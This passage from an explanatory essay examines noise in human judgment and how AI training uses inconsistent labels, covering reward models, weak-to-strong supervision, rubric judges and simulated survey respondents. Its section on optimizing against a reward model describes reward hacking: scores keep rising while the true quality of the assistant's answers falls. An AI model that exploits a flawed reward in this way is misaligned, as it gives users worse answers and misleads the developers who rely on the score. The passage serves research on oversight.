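Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the models made the same choice across every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed 79.6% of the time on average, while models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time. They were surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others.

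The comparison understates how alike a person's sessions were, because each model of a single session used only about 60 answers, while the models of different people used answers from all of their sessions. To measure the effect of small samples alone, the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly. Models of different sessions for these simulated people agreed only 88.6% of the time, so small samples could account for more than half of the disagreement between a real person's models.

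### Models of individual moral judgment

Many people may decide about kidneys in ways that a weighted sum can't express. For example, someone might care whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built models that allow for this and tested them on the kidney data, using 15 people from the first study and 40 from the second. In its simplest form, their model is:

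chance of choosing A = σ( [h₁(a₁) − h₁(b₁)] + [h₂(a₂) − h₂(b₂)] + … )

The a's and b's are the features of the two patients, such as years of life gained. Each h is a curve that converts a feature into points, and σ converts the difference in points into a probability between 0 and 1. In an ordinary logistic model, every h is a straight line. Cousins and colleagues let it take any shape that never switches between rising and falling, so it can jump at a threshold or level off. They also let one feature change the curves for the others.

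Researchers fitted a model to 70% of each person's answers and tested it on the other 30%, repeating this with 20 random splits. They also invented five decision-makers who followed threshold rules and similar shortcuts.

| Share of held-out answers predicted correctly | Flexible model | Logistic model |
|---|---|---|
| First kidney study | 90% | 90% |
| Second kidney study | 90% | 89% |
| Invented decision-makers | 89% | 85% |

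The flexible model did better when the rules contained thresholds, but it made almost no difference for real people. This matches the older finding that a weighted sum approximates most policies well. The flexible model may still describe a person's reasoning better. For one participant, it fitted a rule in which years of life gained mattered only when a patient had no dependents, which the logistic model could not represent. But the evidence for that rule is weak, because the flexible model's accuracy for this person was 78%, compared with 76% for the logistic model, and that gap is smaller than the variation between random splits.

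Occasion noise limits these accuracies, since even a perfect model of someone's policy would fail to predict the answers that depart from it. Across all six repeated pairs in the second study, participants gave their own usual answer 93% of the time. An accuracy of 90% may therefore be close to the maximum, although the researchers chose the repeated pairs to be especially easy or hard, and the test pairs were mostly random.

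### Noise, learning or indecision

A changed answer is not always noise, since the participant may have learned something, have no preference, or have clicked on the wrong patient. Misclicks explain few of the changes in the second kidney study, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes either. Answers that took at least nine seconds were no more stable than quicker ones. On the hard pairs, participants averaged 11 to 14 seconds on answers that departed from their usual choice, compared with 9 or 10 seconds on answers that matched it.

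Close calls are a better explanation. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's weights and used them to score the two patients in a pair. On the hard pairs, the gap between the two scores correlated 0.43 with stability. Part of this correlation is built in, because the repeated answers also helped determine the weights. If someone chooses each of two patients equally often, the fitted weights will tend to score those patients as nearly equal. A cleaner test would estimate the weights from the other pairs only.

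Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who considers two patients equally deserving can choose either one on different days without changing policy. Letting participants declare a tie would help identify such cases. Researchers could also improve one patient's prospects slightly, say by adding a year of life. Someone who was indifferent should then choose that patient every time, while someone torn between considerations that are hard to compare, such as age and dependents, may keep wavering.

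If people have learned something between readings, their answers should move mostly one way and stay there, whereas noise moves answers in both directions equally often and the old answer tends to return. In the lung-cancer course, 107 readings changed from positive to negative at the 1% cutoff between the two days, and 73 changed the other way. With noise alone, we would expect about 90 of each, and a split this uneven would occur only about once in 90 times if the readings were independent. The pathologists may have become slightly stricter, but most of the changes cancelled out.

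The kidney data allow the same check. If participants were working out their views over the two weeks, models of neighbouring sessions should agree more than models of the first and last sessions, and answers should become more stable toward the end. Boerstler and colleagues averaged over all pairs of sessions, which hides any trend. Even a clear trend wouldn't prove that the later answers were better, since people can grow tired or settle on a shortcut.

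Where the changes are noise, asking again is an effective way to reduce it. If someone chooses patient A 86% of the time, the majority of three answers matches their usual choice 95% of the time. If they choose patient A only 60% of the time, the majority matches it just 65% of the time. Close calls like this are also the most informative about how a person trades one consideration against another, so people are least likely to repeat the answers an analyst most needs.

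## What AI training does with inconsistent human labels

AI developers usually collect one or a few human judgments on each of many thousands of examples and train a neural network to predict them. They rarely ask the same person the same question repeatedly. The judgments are called labels, and the people who give them are called labellers or annotators. Chat assistants are often trained with a network of this kind, called a reward model. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

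A network trained this way is a flexible model of its judges, fitted to their judgments as the admissions officer's model was fitted to hers. The cues are the full text of the request and the answer, so nobody has to choose and code them. The network is usually trained on pooled labels from many people, with no input identifying who gave each one, so it can't distinguish one labeller's consistent disagreement with the others from an occasional mistake.

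### What each training objective recovers

Five people might rate the same answer 1, 7, 7, 8 and 8. When labels conflict like this, the network's prediction depends on the training objective, which is the measure of error that training minimizes.

| Training objective | What it recovers | Result for these ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 6.2 |
| Absolute error | Median | 7 |
| Cross-entropy | Proportion of each rating | 20% for 1, 40% for 7, 40% for 8 |
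| Cross-entropy, then choosing the most likely rating | Most common rating | A tie between 7 and 8 |

The squared errors add up to 34.8 for a prediction of 6.2, the mean, and 38 for a prediction of 7, the median. The absolute errors add up to 10.4 for the mean and only 8 for the median. The single low rating pulls the mean below the other four ratings, while the median would be the same if that person had given a 5. If the person misread the scale, the median is the better summary. If they noticed a dangerous mistake that the others missed, both figures are too high, the median more so.

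When a network predicts probabilities, the cross-entropy penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave that label. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the average penalty for predicting that a person will prefer A with probability p is −0.7 × ln(p) − 0.3 × ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7.

Reward models usually produce this probability from two scores, using a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

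chance that people prefer A = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability, as in the model of kidney decisions. A 70% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.85, and a 95% preference to a gap of 2.94. Random mistakes by labellers shrink the gap but don't change which answer scores higher. The gap is the same whether 70% of people firmly prefer A or everyone wavers and picks A 70% of the time.

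### When the majority is wrong

Choosing the most likely answer amounts to taking a majority vote. If each of five labellers independently has a chance e of choosing the wrong one of two answers, the majority is wrong when at least three of them are:

chance of a wrong majority = 10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵

With e = 0.3, this is about 16%. With e = 0.6, it is about 68%.

| Labellers | Majority wrong if each errs 30% of the time | Majority wrong if each errs 60% of the time |
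|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 5 | 16% | 68% |
| 25 | 2% | 85% |
| 101 | Less than 0.01% | 98% |

Slips and guesses can't explain an error rate of 60% on a question with two answers, because blind guessing is wrong only half the time. Something must be drawing people toward the wrong answer, possibly its length. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes evidence that users prefer long responses to concise ones and that reward models can pick up this preference.

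Real collections contain both kinds of case. Suppose labellers err 30% of the time on nine-tenths of the examples and 60% of the time on the rest. A single labeller is wrong on 33% of all examples, a majority of five on 22%, and a very large majority on 10%. As the number of labellers grows, more of the remaining errors fall on the examples that most labellers get wrong. Those examples account for 18% of a single labeller's errors, 32% of the errors of a majority of five, and all the errors of a very large majority.

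A network can produce this effect even if each example has only one label, because it pools labels from similar examples, as a regression does.

Extra votes count for less when the voters' errors are correlated. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the effective number of votes as N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ], where ρ is the average correlation between the voters' errors. With a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. This formula is the reciprocal of the earlier one for averaging repeated answers.

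Using AI systems as the labellers doesn't avoid the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote may have done worse than the best model partly because weak models had as many votes as strong ones, but shared errors also limit what a vote can achieve.

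### Networks that outperform the people they imitate

Chess is a good test of whether a network can outperform its judges, because ratings measure skill independently of anyone's opinion. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, excluding players rated above a chosen limit. The training data contained only the moves and results. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500.

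They did so only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how often a network picks something other than its most likely move. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts people would, blunders included. Zhang and colleagues prove that if each person it imitates is equally likely to have supplied any given move, the network's expected performance at this setting is their average, so it can't outperform the best of them. Near zero, the network always plays the most likely move, which is the majority choice. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%.

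The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player isn't just a noisy version of a 2000-rated one. They support this by showing that the 1500 group's moves were less varied. The meta-analyses show a similar pattern, with models improving much more on novices than on experts.

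In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. Each of the 100 experts got only 20% of the facts right, yet a network trained on their writing answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the right answer was usually the most common. If those 80 had shared one misconception, it would have outnumbered the right answer by about four to one.

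Abreu and colleagues also tested a remedy for shared misconceptions, in which experts write mostly about what they know. The training data then contain more correct statements than a random sample of the experts' beliefs would, and the network can do well even if each expert knows very little overall. A developer who assigns examples to labellers at random loses this advantage.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

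In these experiments, the network had little information about the task beyond what its imperfect experts supplied. Modern language models, by contrast, have already learned a great deal before they are trained on any labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when such a model learns from a less capable labeller. They wanted to learn how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used small models in place of the people.

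They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (same student trained on correct answers − supervisor)

In one image-recognition experiment, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time. The student was right 64.2% of the time when trained on the supervisor's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct answers. Training on the supervisor's labels therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between the supervisor and the student trained on correct answers, or about 42%.

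| Task | Share of the gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | More than 20%, and often more than 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | From near zero with the weakest supervisors to more than 40% when the gap was small |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never more than 20% |

The last row is the most relevant to learning human judgment, and it has the weakest result. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues did much better by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

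A student model can outperform its teacher for reasons that don't apply to a model of the admissions officer, which is built only from her ratings and the cues. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) identifies three mechanisms in simple mathematical models. A student can smooth out noise that its teacher fitted too closely, which is also how bootstrapping helps. It can have built-in assumptions that suit the task better than the teacher's do. It can also learn the easy parts of a task from the teacher and supply the hard parts from its earlier training. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise describes the effect as drawing out features that the student already has.

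Burns and colleagues used a set of science questions to isolate the effect of noise. They chose simple classifiers so that a student could learn from the labels to reproduce its supervisor's answers exactly.

| Errors in the labels | Result |
|---|---|
| Systematic, and easy for the student to copy | Student hardly better than its supervisor |
| Random, with the same overall accuracy | Student much more accurate than the labels |
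| Systematic errors with random ones added | Student about as accurate as the supervisor before the random errors were added |

The last row is judgmental bootstrapping in miniature, since the student removed the noise and kept the policy, including its mistakes.

Human errors may be easier for a model to copy than the small models' errors in the main experiments. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, even though they had more capacity to copy them. But those students had not previously been trained to imitate small models, whereas language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. A future model could therefore be very good at predicting what a labeller will say, including the labeller's mistakes. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their results too optimistic.

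Later research supports the emphasis on the type of error. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied 12 pairs of models across 15 datasets and found that student models gained more from supervisors whose answers differed more from their own. They also found that models make increasingly similar mistakes as they become more capable, so usefully different AI supervisors may be getting harder to find.

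More labels don't remove bias. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its statistical framework, a model trained on biased labels does not converge on the right answer as the data grow. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that models trained by weak supervisors still generally do worse than models trained on correct answers. Its method tries to learn which labels to trust, because confident but wrong labels can do severe damage when the new cases differ from the old ones.

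### Reward models and single annotators

A model can predict people's choices better than their own earlier choices do. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers from an AI assistant and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If every choice had the same chance of departing from the person's usual preference, that chance would be 20%, and a perfect model of their usual preferences would match a new choice 80% of the time, compared with 68% for the person's previous choice. With only 75 repeated comparisons, the true repeat rate could be about 10 percentage points higher or lower.

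The same reasoning applies to a group. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A, and we take the majority view of three people chosen at random.

| Compared with the majority of the three | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A fourth person | 61% |
| One of the three | 79% |
| A model that always chooses A | 78% |

The model agrees with the majority vote of three people far more often than a fourth person does. But it agrees no more often than one of the three does, because that person's own vote helped decide the majority. A fair comparison between a reward model and an annotator therefore has to exclude that annotator's vote from the majority.

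Many datasets don't allow this. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few preference datasets keep each annotator's labels, and that HelpSteer2, a widely used one, publishes only combined scores. Even where individual labels exist, the majority label can be arbitrary. In one dataset, two experts judged each item and disagreed 50.1% of the time, so a tie-breaking rule decided about half of the "majority" labels.

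*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides some evidence that models can improve on ordinary annotation. Its developers checked several ways of labelling preferences against a set of trusted human labels. Language models guided by human labels agreed with the trusted set more often than either people or language models working alone. The comparison tested the labels produced for a reward model, not the reward model's own predictions. As in the X-ray study, a mistake that people generally share would count as correct.

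Better instructions also make single annotators harder to outperform. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which tests reward models on images and text, three annotators judged whether each answer was correct. Clearer instructions raised the rate of unanimous agreement from 61% to 75%. These rates imply that, on average, an annotator agreed with the majority, counting their own vote, 87% of the time before the change and 92% afterwards.

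High agreement can also result from how a company picks its labellers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that OpenAI selected labellers partly for their agreement with its own researchers. A reward model that matches the majority of such a group may predict those labellers' judgments very well but other people's less well.

### Regressing human scores on a language model's evaluations

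Researchers have also returned to the older method of fitting a small formula to human ratings, with a language model supplying the cues. Developers often ask a language model to judge another model's answers, but its scores can be too generous or bunched together. In *Quantitative LLM Judges*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) keep the written evaluation and use regression to predict the score a person would give.

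The language model first writes its evaluation and gives a score. A program turns the text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its content. The regression then predicts the human score:

predicted human score = weights × embedding + weight × language model's score + constant

Training fits only the weights and the constant, and a penalty on large weights limits overfitting. Einhorn's doctors similarly described biopsies and a formula combined their descriptions, but the weights in that formula came from survival times instead of human ratings. The result here is a model of human judges that takes a machine's observations as inputs.

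Sahoo and colleagues tested four versions on four datasets. Two of the datasets contain human ratings. One has summaries rated on a seven-point scale, and the other, HelpSteer2, has general answers rated on a five-point scale. The researchers used two language models, Prometheus, which was trained to evaluate text, and a general-purpose Llama model. They used a tenth of the available training data, or 859 ratings of summaries and about 2,030 of general answers.

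| Human ratings | Language model | Squared error before | Squared error after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Prometheus | 6.35 | 2.63 | 0.317 | 0.323 |
| Summaries | Llama | 4.70 | 2.70 | 0.277 | 0.225 |
| General answers | Prometheus | 2.23 | 1.43 | 0.197 | 0.295 |
| General answers | Llama | 2.19 | 1.37 | 0.223 | 0.290 |

For the summaries, the large reductions in squared error come almost entirely from correcting the level and spread of the scores. A predictor's squared error can't be smaller than the variance of the human ratings times 1 − r², where r is its correlation with them. The figures for Llama therefore imply that the ratings of summaries have a variance of at most 2.84, so giving every summary the average human rating would have brought the error at least that low. The correlations support this reading, since they hardly changed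 for Prometheus and fell for Llama.

For the general answers, the correlations rose noticeably, so the written evaluations contained useful information that was missing from the language model's own scores. Even for these answers, predicting the average rating every time would have given a squared error of at most about 1.49.

The training objective mattered as expected. With Prometheus on the general answers, a version trained to predict the most likely rating matched the human rating exactly 42% of the time, compared with 29% for a version trained to minimize squared error. But the first version had a higher squared error, 1.66 compared with 1.43.

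The other two datasets contain synthetic preferences, so they are weaker evidence about people. In one, which pairs good answers with fluent but seriously flawed ones, the best regression raised accuracy from 65% to 78% for Prometheus and from 62% to 80% for Llama. In the other, Nectar, where GPT-4 ranked the answers, accuracy rose only from 70.7% to 71.1% for Prometheus and fell from 71.0% to 69.4% for Llama. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that their judges "consistently outperform" the original ones, which is too strong given the Nectar results.

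Training the regression takes about a tenth as long as retraining the language model, or less. It reduced squared error with as few as 86 ratings of summaries. But the experiments measure accuracy only against human ratings, so they can't show whether the regression is more accurate than the people whose ratings it predicts.

### Memorizing the labels

A formula with five weights and a constant, fitted to the officer's 100 ratings, absorbs only about 6% of the noise in them. A formula with 100 adjustable weights could reproduce every rating exactly, so it would remove no noise from her ratings of those files. Large networks often have far more adjustable numbers than there are labels, so they could in principle memorize every label, including misclicks.

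A network that memorizes a wrong label on one example can still predict well on others, which researchers call benign overfitting. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), a mathematical study of simple image-recognition networks, shows that when informative data are scarce, the number of examples determines whether overfitting is benign or harmful. When such data are abundant, the student corrects many of the wrong labels early in training, but further training can make the student worse. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that too much optimization makes a student rely too heavily on weak labels.

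Burns and colleagues observed this decline. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. Memorizing examples can't explain a fall that early. The student was probably learning the supervisor's systematic errors, which helped it predict the supervisor's labels on new examples but made it less accurate.

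Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 on the ChatGPT preferences, compared with training to the end. Finding that moment requires correct answers, which are missing when developers most need to learn from imperfect labels. Without correct answers, developers can stop when the student best predicts new labels from the same supervisor, but on the language tasks this did about 10 points worse than stopping at the true best moment.

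### Optimizing against the reward model

In the bootstrapping studies, the cases did not change in response to the formula. The psychiatric patients didn't know Goldberg's weights and couldn't adjust their answers to suit them. But developers train an assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some unusual kind of answer, training makes that kind more common.

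*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example with three possible answers to one request.

| Answer | How often the assistant gives it at first | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

On the assistant's original answers, the scores correlate 0.88 with true quality, which would look excellent in an ordinary test. But the worst answer has the highest score. Suppose the developer has the assistant write several answers independently and keeps the one with the highest score:

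| Answers to choose from | Chance of choosing answer 3 | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.635 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 99% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

A little selection improves quality because it mostly replaces answer 2 with answer 1. More selection picks answer 3 increasingly often, and quality falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimization.

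Gao and colleagues established the pattern for learned reward models in 2023, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges so that they could score any number of answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes their finding that as training moves the assistant away from its starting point, the gold score first rises roughly with the square root of the distance and then declines. The gold score is only a stand-in for human opinion, so the experiment shows what happens when one model imperfectly copies another.

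More recent measurements show the same pattern with a different type of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes an assistant trained on medical questions to satisfy a rubric, a written list of criteria, and tested on a separate set of difficult health questions. The test score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and had fallen to about 28% by step 600, although the training score had risen from about 60% to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the test score fell 22 points from its peak.

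How easily a developer can notice a reward model's errors depends on which outputs they affect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyzes a case with five possible outputs. As optimization becomes stronger, true quality rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 if the reward overrates rare, poor outputs, but it declines from the start if the reward overrates an output that is already common. An ordinary test would probably reveal an error on a common output but could easily miss one on outputs that the assistant hardly ever produces before training.

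*Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that over-optimization comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring outputs. A reward model that ranks excellent answers correctly can guide training well even if it confuses bad answers with terrible ones. But two excellent answers often differ only slightly, and people are least consistent about small differences. When people repeated comparisons for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they preferred the same answer 74% of the time if they had first called it "much better", but only 59% of the time if they had called it "slightly better".

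That lower figure comes from only 29 comparisons. If it is typical, and a person is equally likely to depart from their usual preference in each comparison, they do so about 29% of the time. A developer would then need about 15 independent answers from that person for the majority to match their usual preference 95% of the time.

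## Training a model on considered rather than fast judgments

Fifteen quick answers from one person will usually reveal that person's usual quick answer. A developer who wants the answer the person would give after reading everything and thinking it over has another error to deal with. This is the shift, the systematic difference between a person's fast and considered judgments of the same case:

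fast judgment = considered judgment + shift + noise

Suppose a labeller skims a long, confident answer from an AI assistant on four occasions and rates it 7, 8, 8 and 7 out of 10. When she takes the time to check its claims, she gives it 6. Her quick ratings average 7.5, a shift of 1.5 from her considered rating, and their noise variance is 0.25. One quick rating therefore has an expected squared error of 1.5² + 0.25 = 2.5. Averaging 100 quick ratings only reduces this to about 2.25, because the average settles near 7.5 rather than 6.

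A model fitted to fast judgments has the same problem, because it learns the person's considered policy plus the average shift and any variation in the shift that its cues can predict. A network that reads the whole text can reproduce a more complicated shift than a formula with five cues.

The fast ratings alone are not enough to measure the shift, because a labeller with a considered rating of 7.5 and no shift could produce the same four ratings. Telling the two labellers apart requires considered judgments.

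### An invented data budget

Considered judgments take longer to make, so an analyst needs to know whether a few of them are more useful than many fast ones. Suppose the analyst has 50 considered ratings from the admissions officer and 5,000 fast ones. The officer's considered policy is a weighted sum of five cues plus a constant, so the formula has six coefficients. Her considered ratings are noisy too, since she won't reach exactly the same conclusion every time she thinks a file over. The noise variance is 1 for the considered ratings and 4 for the fast ones. The shift, squared and averaged over the files, is 0.25.

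The earlier formula gives an estimation error of 1 × 6/50 = 0.12 for the considered ratings and 4 × 6/5,000, or about 0.005, for the fast ratings. Adding the shift brings the total error for the fast ratings to about 0.25, roughly twice that for the considered ratings, even though there are 100 times as many fast ratings.

The analyst can reduce the error by applying the fast formula to the 50 files with considered ratings, averaging the differences between its predictions and those ratings, and subtracting that average from all the formula's predictions. If the shift is 0.5 on every file, this correction removes it except for the noise in an average of 50 considered ratings, which is 1/50 = 0.02. The total error is then about 0.025. Without the fast ratings, the analyst would need about 240 considered ratings to do as well.

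The shift may instead vary between files. A hurried officer who relies too much on the test score will overrate applicants with high scores more than others. Suppose the shift varies with the test score, with an average of 0.3 and a variance of 0.16, which again gives a mean square of 0.25. Subtracting the average removes only 0.09 of this. The error is then about 0.19, which is worse than using the 50 considered ratings alone.

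| Ratings used | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 50 considered | 0.12 |
| 5,000 fast, uncorrected | 0.25 |
| 5,000 fast, minus the average shift, if the shift is constant | 0.025 |
| 5,000 fast, minus the average shift, if the shift varies | 0.19 |
| 5,000 fast, with a correction that depends on the test score | 0.04 |

The last row shows what the analyst gains by knowing the form of the shift. A correction with a constant and one weight has only two coefficients to estimate from the 50 considered ratings. If the analyst lets the correction depend on all five cues, the fast ratings cancel out algebraically, leaving the same formula as fitting the 50 considered ratings alone. Fast ratings are therefore useful to the extent that the shift is simpler than the judgment.

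Ignoring the small estimation error in the fast formula, subtracting the average shift does better than using considered ratings alone when:

variance of the shift between cases < considered noise variance × (coefficients − 1) / number of considered ratings

In this example the limit is 5/50 = 0.10, and it rises when the policy is more complicated. With 30 coefficients, the 50 considered ratings would give an error of 0.60, while the corrected fast ratings would give about 0.21 even with the varying shift. Developers who train large networks are closer to the 30-coefficient case, which is the best argument for using fast labels at all.

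When the shift varies, the errors of the considered formula and the corrected fast formula are mostly unrelated, so the analyst can lower the error to about 0.09 by averaging their predictions. But it might be better for the officer to make only considered ratings. If a fast rating takes 30 seconds and a considered one takes half an hour, 5,000 fast ratings take as long as 83 considered ones. With 133 considered ratings and no fast ones, the error would be about 0.045.

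An analyst with 50 considered ratings would struggle to tell whether the shift varies. The ratings' differences from the fast formula would have a variance of about 1.16 if it does and 1.00 if it doesn't, but the standard error of the estimated variance is about 0.2. Detecting the variation this way would take roughly 400 considered ratings. Testing a specific suspicion takes far fewer. If the analyst already suspects that the shift depends on the test score, 50 ratings would probably be enough to show that the differences grow with it.

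### Which cases to label

The research on human judges suggests repeating some cases when collecting both fast and considered ratings. Without repeated considered ratings, the analyst can't tell how much of the difference between a model's prediction and a considered verdict comes from the model's errors. It also helps to collect both kinds of judgment from the same people on the same cases, as the research organization Ought did in its 2018 dataset of fast and slow judgments.

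It makes sense to collect extra considered ratings on unusual cases. A hurried person probably falls back on a routine, so the shift from fast to considered ratings may be largest where the routine is wrong, as in broken-leg cases. But the analyst has to keep the extra cases separate when estimating the average shift. Suppose the shift is 3 on unusual cases, which make up 2% of the pool, and 0.3 on the rest. The true average is about 0.35. If the analyst adds 20 unusual cases to 50 ordinary ones and averages all 70 differences, the estimate is 1.07, and correcting the formula by that amount would make it worse on nearly every case.

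Another recommendation is to have people rate the components of a case and let a formula combine the ratings. The officer would rate the letters, the research experience and the fit with the department separately. Einhorn's doctors and the psychologists in Yu and Kuncel's data were better at rating components than at combining them. Rating components separately may also make considered judgments take less time, because the officer can concentrate on the component she would misjudge in a quick reading.

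AI developers have adopted a version of this with rubrics. A language model scores an answer on several criteria, and a program combines the scores into a reward. José Faustino and three collaborators tested ways to combine such scores in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*. They took 10,000 prompt-answer pairs and had ten language-model judges score each answer, each on a different quality, such as factuality, conciseness or harmlessness. They then fitted two small models to predict an overall rating from the ten scores. One was a neural network with 16 hidden units, and the other was a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each score.

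| Way of combining the ten scores | Mean squared error | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 5.36 | 0.24 |
| Generalized additive model | 3.11 | 0.56 |
| Small neural network | 3.06 | 0.57 |

The learned combinations did much better than equal weights. This is consistent with Dawes's rule of thumb that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per cue, since there were about 1,000 examples for each judge. Using a neural network to represent interactions between the scores added almost nothing, as is also true when modeling many human judges.

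The size of the improvement is uncertain. A plain average can have a low R² just because its scores are too high or too bunched together, and the learned models correct for that automatically. More importantly, a large language model, not a person, gave the overall ratings while playing one of eight invented characters, assigned at random. The experiment shows that a formula can recover how a language model combines qualities, which is weaker evidence about people and no evidence about considered judgment.

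The fitted curves rose steadily with the scores for relevance, reasoning, conciseness and style, but were flat or erratic for harmlessness, privacy and bias. A developer who used such a formula as a reward would give safety little weight without having decided to. The simulated raters may not have cared much about safety, or the sample may have contained too few unsafe answers to reveal how much they cared. Adding unsafe answers would help tell these explanations apart.

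Rubrics don't prevent over-optimization either, as *Rubric Dropout* showed with a medical assistant. The rating of a single component can also be biased, for example if a judge of factuality gives too much credit for citations.

### Testing against a person's own consistency

The natural way to test a model of considered judgment is to hold back some of a person's considered verdicts, have the model predict them, and compare its accuracy with how well the same person reproduces them later. The officer might spend half an hour on each of 100 files, then consider them afresh after several weeks. The test should also include her fast judgments, because if the model matches her considered verdicts no better than those do, she could do at least as well by skimming the file.

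In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used this kind of benchmark to evaluate simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model information about each participant and asked it to answer 150 of the questions as that person would. They removed questions that overlapped with this information. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

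The last column below shows how far each method gets from the score for always choosing the sample's most common answer (0%) to the participants' own consistency (100%).

| Method | Answers predicted correctly | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 50% |
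| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers, with the same information | 75.2% | 79% |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

An earlier version of this study became known for the simpler finding that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. Such ratios make a model look better than it is, since always choosing the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual, scores 75% by the same measure.

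A perfect model of someone's usual answers could exceed the retest figure, which researchers often treat as a ceiling, because the model would have no noise of its own. How much higher it could score depends on how the noise is spread across questions. If every question had two possible answers and people were equally likely to depart from their usual answer on each question, a retest rate of 79.5% would imply that a perfect model could be right 88% of the time. If people instead answered some questions at random and always gave the same answers to the rest, a perfect model could be right no more than 79.5% of the time. Under these assumptions, the best simulation is between 4 and 13 percentage points short of a perfect model.

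The simulations did worse at predicting behaviour. In five economic games played for real money, the average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1 for simulations given the interview and survey answers. It was 0.27 for simulations given only demographic facts, 0.28 for predicting the sample average, and 0.21 for the participants' own retest. The simulated players' choices were too close to the one that earns the most money. Giving the model more information about each person did not reduce this error.

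Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, used written answers instead of interviews. They asked 2,058 people more than 500 questions and built a "digital twin" of each person by giving a language model most of that person's answers. On 17 held-out tasks, the twins' average accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for people's own answers on a retest and 59.2% for random guessing. The twins therefore closed a little over half the gap between guessing and the retest. The accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Park and colleagues.

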